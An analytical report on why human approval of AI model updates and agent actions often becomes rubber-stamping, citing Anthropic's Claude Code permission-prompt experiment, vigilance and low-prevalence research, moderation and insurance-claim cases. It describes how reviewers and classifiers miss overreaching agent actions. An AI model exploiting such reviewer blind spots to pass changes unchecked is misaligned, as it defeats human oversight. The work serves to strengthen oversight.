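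Developers merged only 32% of the requests from Greenkeeper, an older program of the same kind. Some were so annoyed by the number of notifications that they ignored all of them, and others distrusted every update after one had broken their code. Dependabot did better, and He, He and colleagues describe developers as highly receptive to it. However, their study only included projects that had merged at least ten Dependabot requests, which excluded anyone who had ignored it from the start. Even in these projects, developers tended to change the settings to get fewer notifications, and 11.3% of the projects had abandoned Dependabot for an alternative.

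People left Greenkeeper's flood of requests unanswered, while people who use AI coding agents mostly click "approve". The likely reason is that ignoring a Dependabot request doesn't interrupt a developer's work, because the project keeps running on the old library, but an agent that needs permission stops until the user answers. Approving is the quickest way to get it moving again. Mitchell and colleagues point out that the user of an agent has to both get a task done and supervise the agent, and these two jobs conflict when the agent is waiting for permission.

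An organisation that approves model updates can choose which of these situations its reviewers are in. If an unanswered update expires and the old checkpoint stays in service, a tired reviewer causes a delay, and the model may miss a useful correction, just as maintainers who ignore Dependabot may miss a security fix. If the next training run cannot start until somebody approves the last one, the reviewer is under the same pressure as the agent's user.

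GitHub also tried to make each Dependabot request easier to judge by showing a compatibility score, the percentage of automated test runs that passed when other projects made the same update. The score was available for too few updates to reduce developers' suspicion much. Model updates could hardly have such a score, because no other organisation would install the same change to the same model.

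### Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts

Anthropic ran the largest direct test of approval prompts discussed here and published it in August 2026. Its coding agent, Claude Code, traditionally asks the user before running commands. Anthropic wanted to replace most of these prompts with "auto mode", in which a classifier (a model that sorts commands into safe and unsafe) blocks the ones it labels unsafe.

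A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier stopped 937 (89%).

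Anthropic also gives the number of commands that only one of the two stopped, which is enough to fill in the whole table.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Suppose a command runs only if both the classifier and the tester allow it. Together they would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, raising detection from 89.0% with the classifier alone to 89.6%. For about every 175 dangerous commands, the tester would stop one that the classifier would have let through, and the tester would also have to answer all the harmless prompts.

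The testers did particularly badly on the commands that the classifier missed, where they could have been most useful. They caught 6 of those 116 commands, but would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's. Some commands were probably hard for anyone to recognise as dangerous from the text of the prompt. A second reviewer is more useful if they have information that the first one lacks, so an organisation with good automated tests for its model updates would gain little by asking a person to look at the same test results.

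The arithmetic assumes that testers would behave the same way with a classifier in place. They might be less careful, knowing that the classifier was also checking, or more careful, because they would have far fewer prompts to answer.

### Why the testers caught so few

The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Tiredness, habituation and the rarity of dangerous commands could each have contributed.

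The drop could also come from differences between the testers. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 17% and the 5% describe different people. Testers who click through prompts without reading reach the fiftieth sooner than those who read each one, so they may make up more of the late group. If careful testers always caught 30% and hasty ones always caught 4%, an early group that was half careful and half hasty would catch 17%. A late group with only one careful tester in 25 would catch about 5%, even though nobody's attention had declined. Placing the dangerous prompt at a random position in the session, or showing each tester several, would help separate these explanations, but Anthropic's account mentions neither.

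Whatever caused the drop, 17% is already very poor. Limiting every tester to a short session might have tripled the worst group's hit rate, but testers would still have let five out of six dangerous commands through.

Anthropic sells the alternative to manual approval, so it had an interest in this result. The testers were also working in somebody else's code, so they had nothing to lose if a command deleted it, and they may not have known which files mattered. A programmer working on their own project would probably be more careful. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful, and the commands were meant to be obvious.

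Anthropic's records of real use have different weaknesses. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode, perhaps partly according to the task, and a model did the grading.

The experiment leaves out real users' knowledge of what they asked for. In an earlier test on 52 real actions that had gone beyond the user's instructions, the classifier missed 17%. Anthropic found that in these cases the classifier had usually detected the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. A user who asked the agent to "clean up" a pull request knows whether that included overwriting its history. Somebody approving a model update may similarly know its purpose, and could notice that an update meant to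 improve coding has changed how the model talks about medicine.

In the same test, reducing needless interruptions meant missing more overreaching actions. The classifier's quick first check flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions. A slower second check of the flagged actions reduced this to 0.4%, but the share of overreaching actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%. Anthropic accepted this trade-off, which may be sensible for a coding agent but too lenient for an update that reaches every user of a model at once. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

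### Single commands and whole plans

Claude Code users reject only 3% of requests to run a single command, but 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval before it starts work. The same people are evidently able to say no, and often do when asked to approve a plan.

Users often send back a plan as part of working out what to do, and most of the rejected plans were probably not dangerous, so the 39% is not a hit rate. Most single commands are harmless, so 3% might be close to the right rejection rate for them. Plans also arrive less often, and a user can usually understand one without knowing the details of each command.

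Even so, a plan gives the user something to decide, because there are usually several reasonable ways to do a task and the agent cannot fully know which the user prefers. A request to list the files in a folder, by contrast, has only one sensible answer. A person who has answered "yes" to a hundred such requests is used to clicking and has had almost no practice at judging them.

People who get too many of these requests also find ways to stop them. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking. Most of these rules were so broad that they allowed almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. The 3% rejection rate therefore covers only the prompts that users still see, and a strict safeguard may no longer apply to the users it annoyed most.

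### Requests that carry a real choice

For model updates, the evidence favours asking less often, and only when a reviewer could reasonably answer either way. "All tests passed. Approve?" is a poor request because a reviewer with no other information can only agree. A better request would report that the update makes the model more accurate on tax questions but doubles the rate at which it refuses medical ones, and ask whether to deploy it, hold it, or retrain without certain data. The reviewer would have to think about the update to answer. No study has compared these two kinds of request for model updates, so this advice is extrapolated from evidence on plans and reminders.

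Requests should also differ in substance. Ancker's results suggest that a repeated question gets less attention each time, but give little reason to think a new colour or layout would help. If a reviewer has already accepted that the model is weak at Portuguese, the next request need not mention it unless the weakness has grown.

This rule can miss a dangerous change that builds up over many small updates. Suppose that each update makes the model 0.3 percentage points less likely to refuse a harmful request, and that the system alerts a reviewer only to changes of one point or more. After ten updates, the model refuses three points less often, and the reviewer has received no alerts. The system therefore has to compare each proposed update with the last checkpoint that somebody examined thoroughly, as well as with the one currently in use.

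Developers can send fewer requests by combining updates, as some already do with libraries when they upgrade them all shortly before a release. This interrupts the reviewer less often but leaves just as much to read, because a weekly update contains the same number of training examples as the seven daily updates it replaces. A reviewer who gets them all at once may easily exceed the limits on batch size that code review suggests. Combining updates also makes it harder to tell which day's data caused a problem. It works best when the reviewer has an uninterrupted block of time for the review and the system keeps the daily checkpoints so that the developer can restore any of them.

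None of these studies gives a safe number of requests per day. The doctors in Bryant's study ignored nearly all their alerts when they received about one a day, while Claude Code users send back many plans in the middle of a working session. An organisation would have to find its own limit by trial, as with batch size.

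## Keeping reviewers able to notice rare faults: evidence from vigilance and visual search

A reviewer who gets short, infrequent and varied requests still has to notice bad updates, and a good training process makes them rare. If one update in fifty is bad and a reviewer sees one update a day, bad updates will arrive about seven weeks apart on average. A developer who improves the training process may therefore make reviewers worse at catching the faults that remain.

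Psychologists have studied how people detect rare events in two main ways. In vigilance experiments, people watch a display for a long time and report an occasional signal. In visual search experiments, they search hundreds of images for a target that most of them don't contain. Applying results from either to people who approve model updates is an inference.

### Long periods of watching

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators missed more signals the longer they had been on watch. Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem in a laboratory with his Clock Test, published in 1948. People watched a clock hand for two hours and reported its occasional irregular jumps. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly after that. Psychologists call this decline in detecting rare signals the vigilance decrement.

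The decline in vigilance usually appears within 20 to 35 minutes, and half of it comes in the first 15 minutes, according to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*. *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time* notes that it can start within five minutes on demanding tasks. The one-hour session that suits code review would therefore be too long for someone whose only job is to watch.

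Boredom and mental effort are two possible explanations for why people get worse at noticing rare signals over time. Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews argued in 2008 that watching for such signals is hard and stressful mental work, and *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* groups accounts of this kind under "resource depletion". The explanation affects the remedy, because a second task might help a bored reviewer but would probably harm an overworked one. In an experiment for the FAA, the US aviation regulator, 48 men did a two-hour air traffic control task with 4, 8 or 16 targets on the display. Only the men with 16 targets became slower to respond as the session went on, which fits the view that effort causes the decline. However, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* also cites evidence of poor performance under low demands and notes that some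 studies find no decline over time.

Mackworth's signals appeared only briefly, but *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that in medical screening the image stays in view until the reader moves on. A proposed update would also stay in view, so a reviewer whose attention has drifted could reread it. The vigilance decrement is therefore most relevant to someone watching a live dashboard for signs that a new checkpoint is misbehaving, and less relevant to someone who reads a report and then decides.

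### Missing more without seeing less well

A reviewer's hit rate can fall because they have become worse at telling bad updates from good ones, or because they want stronger evidence before they flag anything. Signal detection theory distinguishes between these causes.

The theory assumes that each update looks more or less suspicious to the reviewer. Bad updates look more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap, and the suspicion within each group follows a bell curve. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two curves, in standard deviations. The criterion, written c, is how suspicious an update has to look before the reviewer flags it, measured from the midpoint between the averages. A reviewer with a high criterion flags little. The two rates are then:

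- hit rate = Φ(d′/2 − c)
- false alarm rate = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

A reviewer with a d′ of 2 and a c of 0 has a hit rate of Φ(1), or 84%, and a false alarm rate of Φ(−1), or 16%, where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If the reviewer raises c to 1, the hit rate falls to Φ(0), or 50%, and the false alarm rate falls to Φ(−2), or 2.3%. The reviewer now misses half of the bad updates but can tell good from bad as well as before. When a hit rate drops during a session, as it did among Anthropic's testers, the false alarm rate is needed to tell whether d′ or c has changed.

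Raising the criterion is also the right choice for a reviewer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible. If p is the share of updates that are bad, and a miss counts the same as a false alarm, setting c to ln((1 − p)/p)/d′ minimizes mistakes. The table applies this formula to the reviewer with a d′ of 2.

| Share of updates that are bad | Best criterion | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
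| 50% | 0 | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | 1.10 | 46% | 1.8% |
| 2% | 1.95 | 17% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 2.30 | 10% | 0.05% |

When 2% of updates are bad, a skilled reviewer who tries to be right as often as possible will let through five out of six bad ones, even when they are neither tired nor careless.

The result changes if a miss (approving a bad update) does more harm than a false alarm (holding a good one). If it does 49 times as much harm, the best criterion when 2% of updates are bad goes back to 0 and the hit rate back to 84%. In 1,000 updates, the reviewer would then flag about 17 of the 20 bad ones along with about 155 good ones, and somebody would have to investigate all of them. An organisation that wants a high hit rate has to tell reviewers how much worse a miss is, and must not penalise them for the resulting false alarms.

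### Rare targets in images

People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools among other objects on a noisy background, a little like an airport X-ray. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

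Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, suspected that many of these misses were keypress errors. A person who has pressed "absent" fifty times in a row may press it again just as they see the tool. Fleck and Mitroff ran a similar search with 20 people and let half of them press a key to reverse their previous answer.

| Images with a tool | Missed, no correction possible | Missed, before corrections | Missed, after corrections |
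|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

When people could correct their answers, they fixed most of the extra misses, and almost all their corrections were of misses. They got no feedback, so they must have noticed the tool themselves just after answering.

The figures for people who could not correct themselves also match the theory closely. Their false alarm rate fell from 0.70% to 0.22% to 0.06% as tools became rarer. For these group averages, the formulas give a d′ of about 3.7 at all three levels, while c rises from about 0.6 to 1.0 to 1.4. The calculation is rough, because 0.06% is less than one false alarm per person, but it shows no sign that people became worse at recognising tools.

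Haste probably doesn't explain every miss. When Wolfe and other colleagues later penalised people for answering too quickly, those people still missed many rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff accept that their result may not apply to radiologists, who spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray. Hasty slips are likely from an approver who clicks through prompts, but not from one who spends twenty minutes on an update.

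Fleck and Mitroff also cite a large radiology study that found no significant effect of prevalence, but later research has found the effect in professionals. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025) lists studies of radiologists, American airport screeners and people who match fingerprints. In some of the radiology studies, researchers slipped images with known cancers into the radiologists' ordinary clinical workload.

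Lyu and colleagues then tested how much expertise helps. They asked 25 novices and 21 people with laboratory experience, mostly medical technologists, to judge whether pictured white blood cells were blast cells, which can be a sign of leukaemia. Blasts made up half of the cells at first, and then only 20%. When people learned after each answer whether they had been right, both groups raised their criterion as blasts became rare, and d′ hardly changed. The averages from Lyu's statistical model imply that the hit rate fell from about 64% to 40% for novices, but only from about 77% to 70% for the experienced group.

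Another result from this experiment may matter more for updates. Some people saw the rare blasts with feedback, then began a new block without feedback in which half of the cells were blasts again. They kept their high criterion for all 120 images, and the experts did the same. A reviewer who has approved good updates for months might likewise fail to adjust if training began to produce bad ones regularly, because they would get no feedback on their decisions.

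The rarity of each particular fault probably matters, as well as the overall share of bad updates. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports data from Airport Scanner, a game in which players look for banned items in luggage. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players had less practice at recognising the rarest items, which may explain part of the gap. Reviewers of model updates would have the same disadvantage, because they might see a drop in coding accuracy every month but a new tendency to deceive users perhaps once in their career.

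### Thinking about something else

Recent work suggests that much of the low-prevalence effect comes from mind wandering during long runs of images with no target. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people each do 1,420 searches for a letter T among Ls. After a quarter of the searches, participants answered an on-screen question about whether they had been thinking about the task or something else. They missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and their minds wandered more when targets were rare. Once the statistical models included mind wandering, target prevalence added little to most of the predictions.

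Dewis and colleagues do not conclude that prevalence works only through mind wandering, since several of their models fitted almost equally well and two decades of earlier research point to a direct effect of prevalence. They also could not assign people to daydream, so something else, such as low motivation, might cause both the daydreaming and the misses. But the finding makes it less likely that misses come only from a deliberate, sensible rise in the criterion. A reviewer whose mind has wandered has stopped examining the update, and telling them how serious a miss is will help only if it brings their attention back.

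### When rare faults lead to more flags

Under some conditions, people flag more borderline items when bad items become rare. Levari and colleagues showed people dots ranging from blue to purple and asked which were blue. As Lyu and colleagues recount, people began to call more of the ambiguous dots blue when blue dots became rare. People also judged more neutral faces to be threatening when threatening faces became rare, and rejected more borderline research proposals as unethical when clearly unethical ones disappeared. This widening of a category as its instances become rare is called prevalence-induced concept change. In signal detection terms, people lower their criterion for deciding that an item belongs to the category.

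Which effect occurs seems to depend mainly on feedback. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, had 106 people search for a T among Ls and told them after each answer whether they were right. They were more likely to miss a target when only 20% of the images had one than when 80% did. Another 98 people did the same search without feedback. When targets were rare, they did not miss noticeably more of them but raised more false alarms.

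Lyu and colleagues suggest that people try to balance misses and false alarms. When targets are rare, the mistakes people learn about from feedback are mostly false alarms, so they flag fewer items. Without feedback, a person who keeps answering "no" cannot be sure whether targets are rare or they are missing them.

The low-prevalence effect can occur without feedback. Dewis's participants got none and still missed more targets when targets were rare. Fleck and Mitroff gave none either, but they told people how common the tools would be. People don't need feedback to estimate how common targets are if they already know that targets are rare or can recognise one with confidence. Concept change is most likely when people have no feedback, don't know how common the targets are, and have to apply a vague standard. Even then, it is less reliable than the low-prevalence effect. Without feedback,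 the blood-cell experiment found no significant change in either direction.

The low-prevalence effect probably applies to most reviewers of model updates. They would know from past reviews that nearly all updates are good, and nearly every correction they received would encourage them to flag less. An engineer would soon tell them if they had flagged a good update, but they may learn of a wrong approval late or never.

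Concept change is a greater risk when the standard is a matter of judgement, such as whether a model flatters its users too much. Once the worst flattery is gone, reviewers may start to flag ordinary politeness, and the organisation could wrongly conclude that the updates are getting worse. Keeping a fixed set of past examples, with the agreed decision on each, would let reviewers compare new cases with the old standard.

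### The dispute over decision fatigue

"Decision fatigue" is the idea that making decisions wears people out, so their later decisions are worse or lazier. The best-known evidence comes from Israeli parole boards. As *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* recounts, Danziger and colleagues reported in 2011 that prisoners were much more likely to get parole early in the day, and that their chances recovered after lunch. The usual interpretation is that a tired judge refuses parole because refusing keeps things as they are.

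The comparison is fair only if the order of cases is unrelated to their merits. Danziger and colleagues thought the order was plausibly random, but critics have argued that they overestimated the effect. If prisoners without a lawyer tended to come last before each break, their lower chances would look like an effect of fatigue even if the judges weren't tired.

Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* by studying a Swedish medical advice line, where calls go to whichever nurse is free. Each nurse rates how urgently the caller needs care. Between one and five in the afternoon, nurses near the end of a morning shift work alongside nurses who have just arrived. In the sample, the morning nurses had worked 6.5 hours on average and taken about 26 calls, while the afternoon nurses had worked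 about half an hour and taken 4. Before seeing the data, Andersson and colleagues committed to the predictions that tired nurses would fall back on their own most common rating for each type of complaint and would rate calls as more urgent to be on the safe side.

Neither happened to any meaningful degree. Tired nurses were slightly more likely to choose their usual rating, with odds 1.07 times as high, and their urgency ratings were 0.05 standard deviations higher. Calls before and after breaks differed slightly, but in the direction opposite to the prediction. In all four tests, the data were at least 22 times more likely if fatigue had no effect than if it had the predicted effect.

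Andersson and colleagues also show how easily they could have reached the opposite conclusion, that nurses had decision fatigue. Nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around eight in the morning and 21.1% at around midnight. People who call at midnight may be more ill, and their local clinic is closed, so the increase could occur without fatigue.

The study covers 231,076 calls, but the main tests used fewer than 10,000 of them, enough to rule out a large effect but not a very small one. The researchers measured whether the ratings shifted, not whether they were right, so tired nurses could have made more mistakes in both directions without changing the average. On the other side of the dispute, *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* includes a study of 605,835 earnings forecasts, which became less accurate when analysts had issued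 many in a day. But analysts can choose which company to leave until last, so case order could again explain the result.

The Swedish nurses took a new call every few minutes, and each one needed a real decision. The nurses who answered bedside alarms were waiting for the few that mattered, and they responded more slowly as their shifts went on. Approvers may stay attentive through a normal working day if they have to work something out for each update, but may not if they are waiting for a rare warning.

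### Breaks, feedback and more frequent faults

Researchers have tested breaks against the vigilance decrement for decades, so breaks may help someone watching a dashboard, but there is little evidence that they help reviewers catch rare faults. Fleck and Mitroff's program prompted people to rest after every 200 images, and those who could not correct themselves still missed 31% of the rarest tools. If detection drops by 10–15% in half an hour of watching, as in Mackworth's test and a study that *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques* cites, limiting shifts to 30 minutes can recover about that much. But in the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, making targets rare cut detection from 93% to 70%, and shorter shifts don't change how rare targets are.

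Forcing people to slow down has not removed the prevalence effect, the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* reports several unsuccessful attempts to help people by showing them which parts of an image they hadn't looked at. Adding a second reader has had mixed results. Two recent papers report a smaller effect, one with intrinsic motivation and the other with false feedback and reward. False feedback would be hard to keep up in a real approval system, because reviewers would eventually check whether it was true.

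The most consistent gains come from making targets more common. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) added 50 searches with a known target to 150 ordinary ones and revealed the target after each answer. In an eye-tracking version with 32 students, the hit rate on ordinary searches rose from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant change in false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier experiment in which bursts of frequent targets improved detection but also raised false alarms.

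Becker's students looked at about the same number of items as before, but looked sooner at those resembling the targets they had recently been shown. In another of the experiments, people searched for two kinds of target, and the known ones were all of one kind. Their detection of the other kind did not improve. Planted faults may therefore make reviewers better at finding faults of the same kind without helping them find kinds that nobody thought to plant. The gain also required one extra search for every three ordinary ones.

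An organisation can also raise the share of bad updates among those a person reviews by filtering out good ones first. The reviewer with a d′ of 2 who is trying to make as few mistakes as possible would catch between three and four of the 20 bad updates in an unfiltered set of 1,000. If automatic tests clear 90% of the good updates and wrongly clear 4 of the bad ones, the reviewer sees 114 updates, 16 of them bad. The reviewer would then catch between eight and nine, more than twice as many as without the tests.

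The estimate is probably too generous, because the good updates that remain are the ones the tests flagged, and they will be harder to tell from the bad ones. But the reviewer would have about nine times as long for each update, which might make up for the added difficulty.

Letting reviewers reconsider takes less effort than either of these measures. In Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, it cut misses of the rarest tools from 27% to 10%, although an approver who reads carefully has fewer slips to correct. A short delay before an approval takes effect gives the reviewer time to withdraw it. The software should make withdrawing an approval as easy as giving it, and should not count a withdrawal against the reviewer.

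## Setting time per decision and using machine recommendations: evidence from content moderation and claims review

Even a rested and alert reviewer will rubber-stamp if the job allows only a few seconds for each decision. Content moderators, who decide which posts to remove from a social network, often work under this time pressure. So do some doctors at health insurers, who decide which claims to refuse. In both jobs, the employer largely sets the pace, and software usually picks the cases and sometimes suggests the answer. Someone approving model updates could easily end up in the same position, although nobody has studied whether they would behave the same way.

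### A moderator's working day

*Who Moderates the Social Media Giants* (Barrett, 2020), a report from New York University's Stern business school, describes content moderation largely through interviews with former Facebook moderators. Users and software flagged more than three million items a day, which Facebook sorted into queues by subject. Christopher Gray, who worked for a contractor in Dublin, had eight days of training and first reviewed pornography. For each item, he clicked "ignore", "delete" or "disturbing", the last of which covered the item with a warning.

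Gray says his managers expected an average of 30 to 60 seconds per item, or 600 to 800 items in an eight-hour shift. When the queue backed up, he reviewed 1,000, at less than 29 seconds each. Facebook says its contractors don't enforce quotas and encourage moderators to take as long as they need. But Gray's managers set daily "game plans", which can make moderators hurry even if they aren't called quotas.

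Moderators can work this fast partly because they apply a rulebook. Facebook wrote very specific rules to leave them as little discretion as possible. Its hate-speech rule lists particular comparisons, such as those to insects or bacteria, that moderators must remove. Specific rules make decisions quicker and more consistent, but they work badly in cases that the people who wrote them didn't foresee. In 2016, Facebook removed a famous 1972 photograph of a naked girl fleeing an explosion in Vietnam because its rules banned child nudity. After a public outcry, it restored the picture and added an exception for newsworthy content. A checklist for model updates would also work badly for unforeseen faults, which are the ones that most need a human reviewer.

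Valera Zaicev's experience comes closest to a test of what happens when the pace changes. He reviewed possible threats and hate speech from the former Soviet republics, at first in Facebook's own Dublin offices with a target of 60 to 80 items a day. His employer then moved him to another building and raised the target to 350, which cut his time per item from at least six minutes to about 80 seconds. Zaicev says quality declined, and that moderators under this pressure typically leave up material that perhaps should come down.

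That errs in the same direction as approving a bad update, because "ignore" ends the case quickly and has no immediate consequence. But Zaicev also lost daily contact with Facebook employees who knew the region's slurs and political groups, so the faster pace may not have caused all the decline. He was also considering suing Facebook's contractor, and Facebook's executives told Barrett that its outsourced sites generally ran smoothly.

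Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in 2018 that moderators made the wrong call in more than one in ten cases. Barrett multiplied 10% by the three million items flagged each day to get 300,000 mistakes a day. The estimate is rough because it assumes that moderators reviewed every flagged item, and it doesn't show how many of the mistakes came from haste.

### How an accuracy score can mislead

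Auditors rechecked a sample of each Facebook moderator's decisions, and Facebook generally set a 98% accuracy goal for its moderation sites. A moderator who decides 700 items a day can make 14 mistakes and still meet that goal. Gray and another former moderator, Sean Burke, say they lost their jobs because their scores fell to the mid-90s.

The score measured agreement with an auditor, which is not quite the same as being right. Moderators also had to choose a reason for each removal from a long menu, and a correct removal with the wrong reason counted as an error. They could dispute the auditor's decision, and Clifford Jeudy, who worked at a site in Tampa, estimates that he got about two-thirds of his errors overturned. If his auditors had first scored him at 95%, those reversals would have raised his score to 98.3%. Moderators had good reason to spend time on disputes, since the outcome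 could determine whether they met the target. Former moderators in Tampa described shouting matches and a fist fight.

A 98% accuracy target would work even worse for model updates than for content moderation. Moderators mostly see posts that someone has already flagged, so real violations are fairly common in their queue. Bad updates are probably much rarer, so a reviewer who approved every update could meet the target. Using hit rates and false alarm rates instead would avoid that problem, but the organisation would still have to decide what counts as a bad update before it starts scoring reviewers.

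### What platforms report now

Barrett recommended doubling the number of moderators, but the large platforms have since moved towards automation. The EU's Digital Services Act requires them to publish regular figures on moderation. Automated systems removed 19.3 million (81%) of the 23.8 million ordinary posts and other unpaid items that Meta removed from Facebook in the EU in the first half of 2025, according to the company's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025).

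TikTok automates even more. Social Media Today reports that it removed about 104 million items in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review.

Both companies now have fewer human moderators in the EU. Meta's number fell from about 7,700 to 5,900 between its two most recent reports, according to Social Media Today. TikTok's fell from 6,354 in October 2024 to 3,738 in the first half of 2026, according to Drecksler (2026) in a newsletter on online retail. According to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Meta Replaces Human Content Moderators with AI, Raising Rights Concerns* (2026), Meta is aiming for more than 90% automation by late 2026.

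The share of decisions that Meta automates varies greatly by subject. The table, calculated from Meta's 2025 report, also shows how often Meta restored items after users complained. Some items were restored because of complaints from an earlier period, so the last column is approximate.

| Reason for removal | Removed automatically | Restored, per 100 complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 99% | 27 |
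| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 94% | 55 |
| Hateful conduct | 49% | 12 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15% | 17 |
| Violence and incitement | 11% | 16 |

Complaints succeeded more often in the two categories where software made nearly all the removals. The software may make more mistakes, but there are other explanations. A wrongly removed photo of a statue is easy to put right, while two people can both be unsure whether an insult should have been removed. Someone handling a complaint may also hesitate more to overrule a colleague than to overrule a program.

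An error rate is hard to find in these reports. Meta's main indicator is the share of automated actions that it later reversed, which was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram together. For ordinary Facebook content in the EU's languages, the rate was 10.7% in English and ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese. The rate for every language was above the combined figure, which must therefore include a lot of other material with few reversals. Meta also warns that some reversals don't correct an error and that some errors are never reversed.

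An error rate also depends on its denominator. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content posted on Facebook and Instagram in one quarter of 2025. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts "enforcement precision", the share of the company's actions against content that were justified, at about 91% on Facebook by mid-2026, which means roughly one action in eleven was a mistake. Both figures can be correct because Meta takes no action on most posts. An organisation that approves updates could likewise report its wrongful rejections as a share of all updates or of rejected updates, and neither figure would include the bad updates it failed to stop.

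TikTok reported a moderation accuracy of 99.2% for the first half of 2025 (TikTok, 2025). For the second half, it told regulators that 97.6% of its automated decisions had been confirmed as correct, according to Social Media Today. The company's total removals rose from 27.8 million to about 104 million within a year, so the reports may not count the same things, and the lower figure may not mean that accuracy fell.

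Platforms look much worse when outsiders check their decisions. Independent bodies that settle disputes under the Act overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they resolved, according to eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*. But people mostly take a dispute that far when they expect to win, so this figure is weak evidence about ordinary decisions.

None of these figures separates hurried human decisions from unhurried ones, so they can't show how much time a moderator needs. They do show that human judgement is an inconsistent measure. Instagram's measured rate of nudity rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, and Meta attributes the rise to better training for the reviewers who label the samples. If an organisation retrained its update reviewers, it might likewise record more bad updates even if the updates themselves hadn't changed.

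### Patent examiners with fewer hours

Patent offices provide better evidence about time. An examiner searches for earlier inventions and then decides whether to grant the patent. At some offices, a promoted examiner gets fewer hours for each application. Research cited in *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) found that after these promotions, examiners searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid on average.

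We would normally expect the opposite, because promotion tends to go to capable people, who also have more experience by then. Less time per application is therefore a plausible cause of the decline. The evidence is slightly weaker than an experiment would provide, since a promotion may also change an examiner's motivation or the applications they receive.

Granting a patent is the examiner's equivalent of approving an update. To reject an application, an examiner generally has to find an earlier invention and explain why it matters, so an examiner with less time to search finds fewer grounds for rejection. A reviewer of model updates who has to document a reason for every rejection, but not for an approval, would have the same incentive to approve when time is short. Requiring a short written reason for both would remove some of that incentive, though reviewers in a hurry would soon start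 pasting in the same sentence.

Naito expresses the limit as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items, L is the time needed to review each one properly, and C is the reviewing time available. An organisation with 20 updates a week that need four hours each needs 80 hours of reviewing. One reviewer working 40 hours can review half of the updates properly or spend half the necessary time on each.

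Patent offices cannot easily control V, because anybody may apply. Japan's office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, a surge that the trade press linked to AI-assisted drafting. Model developers have much more control because they decide how many updates to propose, so if their reviewers are overloaded, that is usually the developer's own choice.

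### Cigna's doctors and 1.2 seconds per claim

The clearest documented case of organised rubber-stamping comes from Cigna, an American health insurer. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

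Cigna's software compared each test or treatment with a list of the illnesses for which the company considered it acceptable. If the patient's illness wasn't on the list, the software recommended refusing the claim. Former employees say doctors then signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. One described clicking through 50 in ten seconds.

According to internal records, one doctor, Cheryl Dopke, refused 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. At 1.2 seconds each, this would take about 40 hours, or one working week. Even if she had worked full-time on nothing else for both months, she would have had only about ten seconds per claim, which is too little for a medical review, however rested or dedicated the doctor. Spending five minutes on each claim would have taken around thirty full-time doctors over the same period.

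Cost seems to be the main reason for the system. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary refusal could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so it was less expensive to pay for cheap tests. Refusing claims in bulk made it worthwhile to refuse these too. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list, it expected to refuse more than 17,800 extra claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per claim, which is less than a careful review could have cost.

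Small model updates may create the same problem, because a careful review could cost more than the improvement is worth. The developer could then skip the update or openly release it without human review. Having someone approve the update in a second doesn't make it safer, and people outside the company may wrongly believe that it was checked.

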